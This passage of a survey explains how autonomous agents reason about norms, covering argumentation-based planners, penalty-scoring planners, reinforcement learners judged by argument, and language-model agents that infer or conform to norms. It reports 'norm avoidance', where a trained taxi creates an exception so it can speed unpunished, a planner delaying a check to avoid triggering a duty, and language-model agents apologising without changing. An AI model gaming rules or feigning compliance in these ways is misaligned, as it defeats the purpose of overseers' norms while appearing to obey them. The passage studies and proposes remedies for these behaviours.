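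The number of arguments also grows exponentially with the number of steps. Two agents with two actions each have four joint actions, so there are 4¹⁰ possible ten-step sequences, or more than a million. Each sequence needs its own argument. Oren considers the method practical only for small systems.

### Generating the plans

One way to reduce the number is to argue only about sequences that achieve something. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, plan for a single agent and keep a sequence only if it achieves at least one of the agent's goals. Each action has preconditions, effects and a duration. Each norm has five parts:

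⟨type, trigger, action, deadline, penalty⟩

For example, ⟨obligation, detect poison, stop water, 2, 10⟩ means that an agent that has detected poison in the water supply must begin to shut it off within two time units or incur a penalty of 10.

Shams and colleagues write the planning problem in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver finds the solutions. One rule allows the agent to start any action at any time, which generates every possible sequence of actions. Other rules reject a sequence if an action's preconditions fail during the action, if two incompatible actions overlap, or if the agent achieves none of its goals. Shams and colleagues prove that the remaining sequences are exactly the agent's plans.

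No rule throws out a plan because it breaks a norm. Violations only lower its score. If *G*(π) is the set of goals that plan π achieves and *V*(π) is the set of violations it commits, its utility is

*U*(π) = Σ value(*g*) − Σ penalty(*n*), for *g* in *G*(π) and *n* in *V*(π)

The paper's example is an agent that advises rescue workers after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. The penalty is 5 for starting to build a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, and 10 for failing to shut off poisoned water. One plan in the solver's output only runs the hospital and is worth 25. Another achieves both goals but starts the shelter too soon after two separate detections of a shock, which counts as two violations, so it is worth 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33. A third achieves both goals without a violation and is worth 43, so the agent chooses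 it. The example demonstrates that the program works, but the paper reports no tests of speed or comparisons with other planners.

### Finding conflicts from their timing

To explain to the rescue workers why a plan leaves out a goal, the agent needs to know which goals and norms were in conflict, and a score does not show this. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, identify these conflicts from the times when each goal and norm applies. In their example, the hospital must have medics, water and medicine from time 5 to time 8, and the camp must be ready at time 15.

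Suppose a norm is in force from time *s* up to time *e* and concerns an action that takes *d* time units. An agent that performs the action while the norm is in force will finish it in the interval [*s* + *d*, *e* + *d*). If a goal has to hold from *m* to *n*, then:

- An obligation conflicts with the goal if the action would undo something the goal requires and [*s* + *d*, *e* + *d*) lies entirely within [*m*, *n*].
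- A prohibition conflicts with the goal if the action would bring about something the goal requires and the two intervals overlap.
- An obligation conflicts with a prohibition on the same action if the prohibition is in force for the whole period of the obligation.
- Two obligations conflict if their actions cannot overlap and carrying out one takes up all the time allowed for starting the other.

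Two goals conflict if they require incompatible things at the same time. The conditions for obligations are strict because Shams and colleagues want to find only conflicts that rescheduling within the plan's deadlines could not avoid.

The earthquake example now has three norms. The agent must not build a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock. It must shut off the water within two time units of detecting contamination, and it must not shut off the water within three time units of finishing a shelter. The table compares four plans, all of which have the camp ready on time.

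| Plan | Starts checking the water | Finishes the shelter | Starts shutting off the water | Hospital runs from 5 to 8 | Norms broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 14 | 15 | yes | ban on shutting off the water |
| B | 5 | 15 | 15 | yes | duty to shut off the water, and the ban |
| C | 7 | 13 | 8 | no, medicine arrives at 16 | none |
| D | 9 | 13 | 15 | no, medicine arrives at 15 | duty to shut off the water, and the ban |

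In plan B, the check ends at 6, so the agent must start shutting off the water at 6 or 7. The job takes one time unit, so the water would be off by 7 or 8. This duty conflicts with the hospital, which still needs water then. In plan A, the same duty applies from 15 to 17, long after the hospital has closed. But the agent finished the shelter at 14, so it is banned from shutting off the water from 14 to 17 and must break either the duty or the ban.

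Plan A does well partly because the agent puts off checking the water. The check triggers the duty, and in this model it always finds contamination. An agent that doesn't check until time 14 has no duty to protect the patients from the water they are drinking at time 5. A planner that tries to avoid violations can therefore favor plans that avoid inconvenient information. A duty triggered by the contamination itself would remove this loophole, and Shams and colleagues mention norms triggered by states of the world as a possible extension.

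### From conflicts to a best plan

The agent builds one argument for each plan, one for each goal that at least one plan achieves, and one for each norm that a plan triggers. A goal attacks every plan that fails to achieve it, and a norm attacks a plan that breaks it. Conflicting goals and norms attack each other, and the agent's preferences decide which of those attacks succeed.

In the example of the qualification and the strike, the goal of striking attacks plans 1, 2 and 3, which do not achieve it. The goal of qualifying attacks plan 4. The duty to attend the meeting attacks plan 5, and the duty and the strike attack each other. If the agent would rather strike than respect the duty, the strike defeats the duty. The duty was plan 5's only attacker, so plan 5 is the best. If the agent ranks both norms above the strike, the duty defeats both the strike and plan 5. Plan 1 then has no attacker,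 so the agent attends the meeting, qualifies and does not strike.

Shams and colleagues select the plan here with the grounded extension, Dung's cautious outcome. If the agent has no preference between the strike and the duty, the two defeat each other and the grounded extension contains no plan. The same deadlock could leave the traveller without a hotel. In *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues avoid it by accepting a plan if its argument belongs to at least one preferred extension, whereas Modgil and Luck require an argument to belong to all of them. The weaker test suits choices between actions, because an agent that cannot rank two goals should normally pursue one instead of giving up both.

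A plan passes the weaker test only if every goal it leaves out and every norm it breaks loses to something else the agent accepts. A plan that leaves out a goal for no reason fails, even if it breaks no norm. Plan C, for example, fails because no norm prevented the agent from fetching the medicine earlier, so nothing defeats the hospital's objection to the plan.

The 2019 paper nevertheless counts plans A, B and C as defensible. Some of the attacks in its diagrams, such as one between the hospital and the ban on shutting off its water, do not follow from its own definitions. Under those definitions, only plan A is defensible. Plan A is the best either way, so the final choice does not change.

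If several plans are defensible, the agent compares the goals they achieve. One set of goals is at least as good as another if, for every goal found only in the second set, the first set contains a preferred goal that the second lacks. One highly ranked goal can therefore outweigh any number of lower-ranked ones. If the preferences are too incomplete for this comparison, the agent counts the goals. If plans are equal on goals, it compares the norms they violate in the same way, and counts them if necessary. Plan A beats plan B at this stage because it has one violation and plan B has two.

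Counting violations is a crude substitute for ranking norms, because an agent without a ranking will choose one serious violation over two trivial ones. The agent also compares plans by their goals before their norms, so it may accept several more violations to achieve one extra goal, provided that the plan is defensible. A designer who dislikes this can have the agent compare norms first.

### Explaining the chosen plan

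The arguments that support a plan can also explain it. Shams and colleagues do this through a Socratic discussion, a game in which one player defends a plan and the other keeps asking about its shortcomings. The defender must answer each objection with an argument that attacks it. If the plan is defensible, the defender can always win.

In their example, an agent wants to go on strike, submit a report that it can finish only at the office, and earn a certificate. Its plan achieves the strike and the certificate. The questioner asks why the plan leaves out the report, and the defender answers that submitting it conflicts with the strike, which the plan achieves. The questioner then asks why the plan breaks the duty to attend a meeting. The defender replies that this duty conflicts with another norm, the duty to attend an interview, which the agent obeys.

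These answers identify what the agent gained in exchange for each thing it gave up, which is more useful to a person than a total score, but they do not show that the plan is better than all the others. In the same example, another plan that submits the report and leaves out the strike ranks equally high, and the defender could justify it with the same answers in reverse. The comparison that ranks the plans takes place outside the discussion.

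The explanation can also leave out the agent's preferences. When asked why plan 5 may break the duty to attend, the defender says that the strike defeats the duty. This is only because the agent prefers the strike, and a person who disagreed with that preference would not learn that it had decided the matter. Shams and colleagues acknowledge this and intend to add preferences to the dialogue. Oren's version would already reveal them, because it treats preferences as arguments. Shams and colleagues left the question of whether people find such explanations convincing for later tests.

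### Adding up penalty points

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, return to using numbers instead of an exchange of arguments. Their agent adds up the penalty points each plan would incur before picking one. They designed it for emergencies in which an agent may have to break rules, and to help policymakers simulate people who break rules when it suits them.

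The designer writes the rules in an extended version of AOPL, a language for authorizations and obligations. A rule can permit, forbid or require an action under certain conditions. Rules that include the word "normally" can have exceptions, and the designer can state which of two such rules takes precedence. Each rule has a label, to which the designer attaches a penalty. The rule about pedestrians at a location *L* looks like this:

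*r6*(*L*): obl(stop(*L*)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(*L*)

penalty(*r6*(*L*), 3)

The penalty can vary with the seriousness of the offence. On roads with a limit below 55 mph, the speeding rule applies to a driver who exceeds the limit by more than 5 mph. The penalty is 1 point for exceeding it by less than 10 mph, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph, and 3 points for 20 mph or more.

A program translates the rules into answer set programming. At each step of a plan, the solver determines which rules apply and checks for three kinds of violation: doing something forbidden, failing to do something required, and doing something that the agent has an obligation not to do. If *p*(*r*, *i*) is the penalty for breaking rule *r* at step *i*, the total for the plan is

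*P* = Σ *p*(*r*, *i*) over all violations (*r*, *i*)

An action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties. The solver also adds up the time. Driving from one location to the next takes 5 time units at more than 55 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph and 15 units at lower speeds. A stop takes 2 units.

### The fast route and the lawful route

In the main example, a self-driving car has to get from location 6 to location 10 on a small map. The short route passes a "Do not enter" sign, and a stopped school bus blocks part of the long one. The person who controls the car declares in advance whether the trip is an emergency.

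In an emergency, the car takes the short route. It passes the sign and drives at 45 mph where the limit is 15, at 85 where it is 45, at 45 where it is 15, and at 85 where it is 25. These five violations carry 3 points each, for a total of 15, and the trip takes 10 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 30 time units. On an ordinary trip, the car takes the long route, obeys the rules and waits for the school bus. It gets 0 points, and the trip takes 67 time units.

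The emergency plan shows a weakness in the scale. Someone who drives at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone already gets the maximum of 3 points, so going faster adds no points. On these scores alone, driving at 85 mph on all four roads would take only 20 time units and still incur 15 points. The reported plan is the fastest only if something else in the model limits speed on the 15 mph roads.

In emergency mode, the solver first finds the shortest possible time and uses penalties only to choose among plans that take equally long. A plan that saves one time unit wins even if it incurs 100 more penalty points, so raising an ordinary penalty cannot make the car take a slower route. On an ordinary trip the order is reversed, and the car will accept any delay to avoid a single point. Neither mode lets a large gain in one outweigh a small loss in the other, whereas in the 2017 utility function by Shams and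 colleagues, a goal can outweigh penalties up to its own value. Tummala and Inclezan suggest another mode that sets a time limit and minimises penalties within it.

Ordinary penalties cannot protect a pedestrian from a car in emergency mode, so Tummala and Inclezan make some rules unbreakable. They give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, and add a constraint that rejects any plan incurring it. The number only marks plans for rejection, and the solver never weighs it against anything. These norms are again rigidly enforced, but by the agent's planner rather than by changes to the roads.

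It also brings back the problem of the ambulance and the park. If every available plan would break a protected rule, the solver returns no plan. Tummala and Inclezan discuss such dilemmas using the trolley problem, in which someone must choose between harms to different people. They allow the controller to replace the constraint with an instruction to minimise harmful violations before considering anything else. The agent can then break the rule, but only to prevent more harm of the same kind.

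### Run times and the quality of plans

Tummala and Inclezan compared their system with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, whose "risky" mode ignored the rules and looked for the plan with the fewest actions. One set of tests took place in a simulated building of nine rooms with locked doors, fires and contamination, and the other used the traffic map. Each run time in the table is an average of ten runs, and each cell shows the range across all scenarios and both modes.

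| Scenarios | Earlier system | New system | New system after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 in the building | 2.27–3.40 s | 0.15–0.42 s | not reported |
| 10 in traffic, with 6 possible speeds | 0.59–1.84 s | 3.60–5.51 s | 2.65–3.45 s |
| 3 in traffic, with 11 possible speeds | 0.60–1.20 s | 12.56–18.63 s | 4.53–5.96 s |

The new system was about ten times faster in the building, probably because the earlier one calculated more complicated measures, such as the percentage of a plan's actions that the rules explicitly permitted. In traffic it was slower, since it also had to find the best speed for each road. The revision saved time by ignoring rules about actions that the car could not physically perform at that moment. But it still took several seconds to plan for a map with 14 locations, which is too slow for a car that has to react to a pedestrian, though it may be acceptable for choosing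 a route before setting off.

The plans improved in important ways. In one emergency scenario, the earlier system drove through a crossing while people were on it, and the new one stopped for them. The new system's emergency plans were longer than the earlier system's in six of the 13 traffic scenarios because it stopped for pedestrians or school buses. The earlier system also chose pointless speeds, such as 5 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. But Tummala and Inclezan judge plans by the criteria their own system optimises, so it was bound to do well. They did not ask drivers or traffic experts to compare the plans.

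### Scores compared with arguments

Adding up penalties solves the problem of repeated threats, which Modgil and Luck's method leaves open. Suppose the beach is worth 5 to the traveller, and the Leipzig money and its office are worth 3 each. The beach outweighs either loss alone, but a planner that adds the losses gets 6 and books the cheap hotel.

If the rules are consistent and unambiguous, the solver is guaranteed to find the best plan for the chosen mode, but the quality of that plan depends on the numbers used. Tummala and Inclezan offer their three-point scale only as an illustration and leave the real values to experts in ethics and traffic. Adding up the penalties also assumes that every one will be imposed, although an agent that expects to escape detection would discount them. Arguments need only a ranking, which may be easier to obtain than a number for every goal and norm, but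 an incomplete ranking can leave the agent with several best plans or make it fall back on counting.

Requiring rules to be unambiguous excludes some of the disputes for which argument is most useful. Tummala and Inclezan consider a policy badly designed if one rule normally permits an action, another normally forbids it, and nobody has said which takes precedence. They leave such cases to later work. In Modgil's framework, this is an ordinary deadlock, which someone can break by arguing that one rule matters more in the circumstances.

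Both approaches can explain a plan. The solver's output lists each broken rule, the step at which the agent broke it and the penalty points incurred. A person can see from this why the emergency route incurred 15 points, but not why passing a "Do not enter" sign carries the same penalty as speeding. An explanation from Shams and colleagues names the goal or norm that the agent put first, but omits how much the agent stood to gain or lose.

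The agent cannot contest a penalty in either approach. Tummala and Inclezan's car cannot argue that the sign was out of date, and its controller decides whether a trip counts as an emergency. In the hotel dispute, by contrast, the traveller had to give a reason for treating its case as exceptional, and the others could have challenged that reason. The dialogues of Shams and colleagues don't let an agent contest a penalty either, because one agent plays both sides and no enforcer takes part. Oren comes closer when he suggests that several agents could argue over a course of action by stating their goals, norms and preferences.

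A planner can still calculate in advance what a successful objection would be worth, although it has no means of arguing the case. In the 2017 earthquake example, the plan worth 33 lost 10 points for building too soon after two detections of a shock. If the agent could convince an enforcer that the instrument had recorded passing lorries both times, the penalties would disappear and the plan would be worth 43, as much as the best one.

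## Agents that learn norms or read them in plain language

The traveller in the Hawaii dispute can explain why it wants to stay on the beach, because its desire comes from a written rule. Many agents have no such rules. An agent that learns by trial and error has only numerical estimates of how well each action will turn out. An agent built on a language model has tendencies learned from text, which nobody can look up in a goal base. An enforcer therefore cannot read what such an agent intends, and the agent may be unable to give its real reasons.

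### Reward as the training signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. When an action leads to a new state *s*′ and brings a reward *R*, the agent adjusts its estimate:

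*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α(*R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))

Here α is the speed of learning, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′.

A designer can punish a violation by reducing the reward *R*. This makes the agent less likely to repeat the action, but the agent does not learn which norm it broke and cannot reply. Its estimates also combine the value of the task with the penalty, so nobody can tell from them how it ranks the two.

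AJAR, short for "A Judging Agents-based RL-framework", uses argument to set the reward. Benoît Alcaraz, who developed it with colleagues, explains it in his doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Each judging agent is responsible for one moral value and has a set of arguments with attacks between them. Some arguments count in favour of what the learning agent did and some count against it, while neutral ones only attack other arguments. After each action, the judge keeps the arguments that apply to the new state and finds their grounded extension, Dung's cautious outcome. It can then calculate a score:

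score = pros / (pros + cons)

where pros and cons are the numbers of favourable and unfavourable arguments in the extension. If there are none of either, the score is ½. Suppose a judge concerned with the environment has only the argument that a machine's emissions are high. The score is 0. If the machine rarely runs, the neutral argument "not often activated" defeats the first one, and the score rises to ½.

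AJAR combines the judges' scores with the reward for the agent's main task. Alcaraz accepts this for ethical compromises but not for norms, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. If a violation earned 100 points and carried a penalty of 10, the agent would learn to commit it. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation would not work either, because it would raise a negative reward to zero, so the agent could gain from a violation, and a second violation would add no penalty.

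### From arguments to a violation signal

Alcaraz's later design, π-NoCCHIO, keeps rewards and violations apart. Its name refers to the puppet Pinocchio, whose companion Jiminy Cricket advises him on right and wrong. Each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, has an "avatar", a program that holds the stakeholder's arguments about when a norm applies. After every action during training, the system goes through six steps:

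1. It turns the raw state into facts, such as "on the road" or "in a city".
2. Each avatar uses the facts to build arguments about each norm.
3. A judge pools the avatars' arguments into one Dung framework for each norm. The norm itself is one of the arguments, and exceptions attack it.
4. The judge finds the grounded extension. If arguments that attack each other leave the norm undecided, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie. If it does not, the norm does not apply.
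5. If the norm is in the extension and the agent has not complied, the judge returns −1 for that norm. Otherwise it returns 0.
6. The agent updates two separate sets of estimates, one for rewards and one for violations.

To choose an action, the agent first keeps those with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

Suppose a self-driving taxi stops on a city road next to an almost empty car park. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's avatar attacks this norm by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi, and the police avatar attacks that argument by replying that there is a parking space nearby. The norm therefore still applies, and the judge returns −1 because the taxi broke it. A second norm forbids speeding. The company's avatar argues that there is no traffic, and the police avatar replies that cities allow no exceptions, so this norm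 also applies. The judge returns 0 because the stationary taxi complies with it.

Once the taxi has finished training, it might have these estimates when a customer is waiting at the roadside, the speed limit is 50 km/h and there is a parking space nearby:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
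| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. Alcaraz also describes a more tolerant version, which keeps every action whose expected number of violations is within a chosen margin of the lowest. With a margin of 0.3, for example, an agent could accept a 20 per cent risk of a violation to get a higher reward.

The designers can remove the avatars after training, which keeps the stakeholders' information private. Investigators could reconnect the avatars after an accident to see which norms applied, though the taxi could not explain its actions as in an accountability hearing.

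The stakeholders argue only with one another, so the taxi cannot contest a violation as it could in Modgil and Luck's dialogue. The signal works because the designers built the taxi to avoid violations before considering anything else, so it does not have to hinder anything the taxi intends. The designers cannot do this for agents built by others that join an open system.

### The taxi experiments

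Alcaraz tested the design on a 10 × 10 grid of roads, pavements and walls. The taxi could collect one passenger on the road or another at a parking place, and it earned 100 points for a delivery. It lost 1 point for each move, or half a point at high speed, and 5 points for using the parking place. Three norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took 2 million steps, or about ten minutes.

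The best possible score without a violation was 79, and the trained taxi scored 77. It lost 2 points because it could not tell exactly when morning would end, which affected whether it was allowed to stop on the road. In another version, the speeding norm sometimes applied regardless of any exception, as if a person had intervened, and the taxi learned to obey the norm. A fourth grid offered a short cut across the pavement. A taxi that tolerated one violation took it and earned more than the strict taxi, which did not.

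These results show that a learning agent can follow norms whose exceptions depend on argument. But Alcaraz compared only two versions of his own agent, in a world with three norms and ready-made facts, so the experiments do not show that argued judgments work better than fixed penalties. Evaluating the arguments is unlikely to be the bottleneck, since finding the grounded extension of 2,000 arguments with 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average. Writing the arguments is harder, so the thesis includes an algorithm, ARIA, that extracts exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour.

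### Learning to create an exception

In one version of the grid, the taxi lost no points for moving until it had a passenger, and it earned 45 points for a pickup at the parking place. The taxi company's avatar counted any taxi with a passenger in the evening as late, and lateness suspended the speeding norm. The taxi learned to wait for the evening and then drive fast, which broke no norm, so the judges had nothing to punish. It reached the maximum score of 140.5, which matches 45 points for the pickup plus 100 for the delivery, minus half a point for each of nine fast moves. At the legal speed, it would have lost 9 points for those moves instead of 4.5.

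Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. An agent obeys the letter of a norm but gets around its purpose, for instance by bringing about an exception. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs so that they could go out for walks. The planner in the earthquake example did something similar when it put off checking the water and so delayed the event that would trigger its duty.

To discourage norm avoidance, the agent has to keep track of whether it caused the exception. Let *D*(*s*, *a*) be its estimate of how likely an exception is to suspend the norm after action *a*. The agent is responsible for the exception if it chose *a* although another available action *x* had

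*D*(*s*, *x*) < *D*(*s*, *a*)

Alcaraz's simplest remedy, Lex, first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms the agent itself suspended, and finally maximises reward. Lex-C also searches for a fully compliant way to reach the agent's goals, even if someone else caused the exception. Lex-O is more lenient when the agent suspended a norm while pursuing another legitimate goal.

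Alcaraz tried these remedies in six small scenarios. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it gains by waiting for extra passengers and then speeding. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one scenario, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. But the scenarios follow his definition of norm avoidance, and the correct answer is debatable in the one that Lex-C failed. There, an agent shares energy with its neighbours, which also entitles it to buy more for itself, and Alcaraz thinks it should do so. None of the remedies covers agents that create exceptions for one another.

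In a live dialogue, an enforcer could object that the taxi had waited on purpose. Alcaraz's judges can raise this objection only if somebody wrote it before training and the taxi's state records the wait.

### Recognising norms in stories

Language-model agents can receive norms as ordinary text, so nobody has to translate them into logic. But *Contemporary Agent Technology* explains that telling a model something does not change its stored knowledge. A norm in the prompt lasts only for the current session, and changing the model itself requires expensive retraining. No one can inspect how the model ranks the norm against its other goals, so researchers have to test its behaviour.

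*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested whether five models could recognise norms in 30 short stories and in comic-strip versions of them. The stories covered five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room. Characters obeyed or broke the norm, and bystanders praised, advised, scolded or ignored them. In some stories, a character also punished bystanders who had not punished a violator, as in Axelrod's metanorm.

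The models answered eight questions about each story. They were right 95.33 per cent of the time on text and 83.58 per cent on images. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75 and 92.5 per cent, and LLaMa-4 Maverick did worst, with 92 and 76.66 per cent. Metanorms were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent for simple violations. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

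The test used stories written by GPT-4o and covered norms that had certainly appeared in the models' training data. Its questions were only about other people's behaviour. A model can identify that someone in a story should have knocked and still break a norm that gets in the way of its own task.

### Working out a hidden norm

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether an agent could discover a norm it had not been told about. They chose 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a star symbol or writing "plok" instead of "therefore", so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. A newcomer that did not know the norm worked on difficult multiple-choice questions with two agents that did. Over three rounds, the agents could read one another's reasoning and improve their answers. But if the newcomer's message broke the norm, the others answered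 only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the 50 questions went on.

The silence punished the newcomer by hindering its goal of answering correctly, but did not show which rule it had broken. A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates almost never followed the norm, even when it ran on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent.

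Wynn and colleagues then gave a newcomer running on a small model, Gemma-3 4B, a separate component that edited its messages to fit the norm. With Gemma 4 31B in this component, the newcomer followed the norm 68.5 per cent of the time. With Qwen3 8B the figure was 35.8 per cent, and with GPT-5 Nano it was 34.5 per cent. The type of norm also made a large difference:

| What the norm required | Average rate of compliance |
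|---|---|
| a local edit, such as inserting a symbol | 61% |
| control of the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| replacing an ordinary word with an invented one | 30% |
| using a word an exact number of times | 17% |

Some differences had little to do with difficulty. In one set-up, the newcomer obeyed a norm to start with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but the equivalent norm for "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time.

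In another test, individual members of the group had habits that nobody enforced. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more it also copied these habits. One component correctly inferred that messages had to include a lightning symbol, but it also mistook three habits for requirements: a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied the habits somewhat less.

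Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The newcomers instead became much worse at both answering the questions and following the norm, and even with Gemma 4 31B both scores fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without identifying which parts the group enforces.

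The components ran on fairly small models, so stronger models might do better. The task would also have been much easier if the group had explained its silence. In Modgil and Luck's dialogue, an enforcer states the norm and the sanction, and the agent can ask about both. The experiment gives a reason to explain sanctions to language-model agents, although it did not test whether explanations help.

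### Following the majority

Language models also tend to follow a majority. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave models questions the models could answer correctly on their own. The prompt then listed other participants who had all given the same wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer, more often when the majority was larger or the model was less certain.

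A model might switch to its peers' position because they seem better informed, or because it acts as if their approval matters. Only the second tendency gives enforcers a possible sanction, since they can grant or withhold approval. Anagnou and Salge report that Bito and colleagues separated the two tendencies in simulated meetings, where models heard their peers argue for the other option and then voted on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models responded to social pressure, for example by conforming more when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when the vote would count in a performance review.

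Such models resemble Lopez y Lopez's simple imitators, which comply with a norm when other agents do. Imitation would help an enforcer while most agents comply, but it could spread violations once most do not. The other participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were only lines in a prompt and could not respond, so the experiment did not test how agents influence one another in a live group.

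### Whether the older models fit

Anagnou and Salge argue that the explicit models of norms are unsuitable for studying norms among language models because they assume that somebody designed the agent's mind. In earlier research, experimenters chose how agents would adopt norms, for example through learning or punishment. They counted a norm as established once a set share of the agents followed it, a threshold that ranged from 35 to 100 per cent across studies. Researchers may not know how norms arise among language models, just as they may not know how they arise among animals. If they look only for human-like reasoning, they may miss norms that arise in some other way.

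Anagnou and Salge propose to identify norms by three tests of group behaviour:

- The members' behaviour becomes more alike.
- Rewards or punishments among the members maintain the pattern, so it typically disappears if they can no longer affect one another in this way.
- Repeated runs under similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, 24 language-model agents met in pairs and each chose one of ten names. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each group settled on a single name, which varied between runs, so Anagnou and Salge count the result as a norm. A race between trading firms to react fastest fails the third test, because competition pushes every such market towards the highest possible speed.

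A sanction works only if the agent has a "stake", something it acts as if it cares about. This loosens Modgil and Luck's condition that a punishment must hinder an intention. In the naming experiment, the instruction to maximise points supplied the stake. In ordinary use, a purchasing agent may have instructions to "get a good deal" while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Nobody has written down which matters more, so an enforcer would have to test which threats change its behaviour.

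To address the same problem, Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, propose adding explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, messages with fixed meanings, norms, and ways to argue and negotiate to language-model agents. They object to leaving norms to training because a norm matters most when someone has a reason to break it. People accept that a driver may speed to get a partner in labour to hospital, but such violations are rare and varied, so a model has few examples to learn from.

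They suggest starting with a conventional agent and using a language model for particular tasks. In the Hawaii dispute, a conventional program could store the norms and the traveller's intentions, ask a language model to write the arguments, and book only the hotel that the justified arguments support. Enforcers could then read the intentions, and the older framework would apply because somebody had designed that part of the agent. The language model might still write persuasive arguments that had nothing to do with how it reached its conclusion.

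Dignum and Dignum also say that current systems are notoriously weak at working out which arguments support or refute others. Models have become much better at reasoning since 2025, so this objection to using them in such a design is now weaker.

The two proposals are fairly compatible because they suit different purposes. Anagnou and Salge consider building norms into agents promising, but point out that this cannot show which norms language models develop by themselves. A designer of a travel office can follow Dignum and Dignum, but studying how thousands of independently built agents behave together needs tests like Anagnou and Salge's.

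### Sanctions without argument

No published experiment appears to have tested argued sanctions on language-model agents, in which an enforcer gives reasons for a punishment or reward and the agent can dispute them before it acts. Experiments with punishment alone have had mixed results. Anagnou and Salge describe a game in which agents decided how much to give one another and could spend resources to punish. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than they did when they couldn't punish, while those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources. In another experiment, researchers prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished anyone who punished cheating.

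A direct test could give some agents only a threat and others the same threat with reasons and a chance to reply. It would have to measure what the agents did afterwards, because Anagnou and Salge warn that language-model agents may apologise and promise to change without changing. In Modgil and Luck's framework, an agent that loses the argument automatically adopts the normative goal, whereas a language-model agent could concede every point and still book the hotel on the beach.
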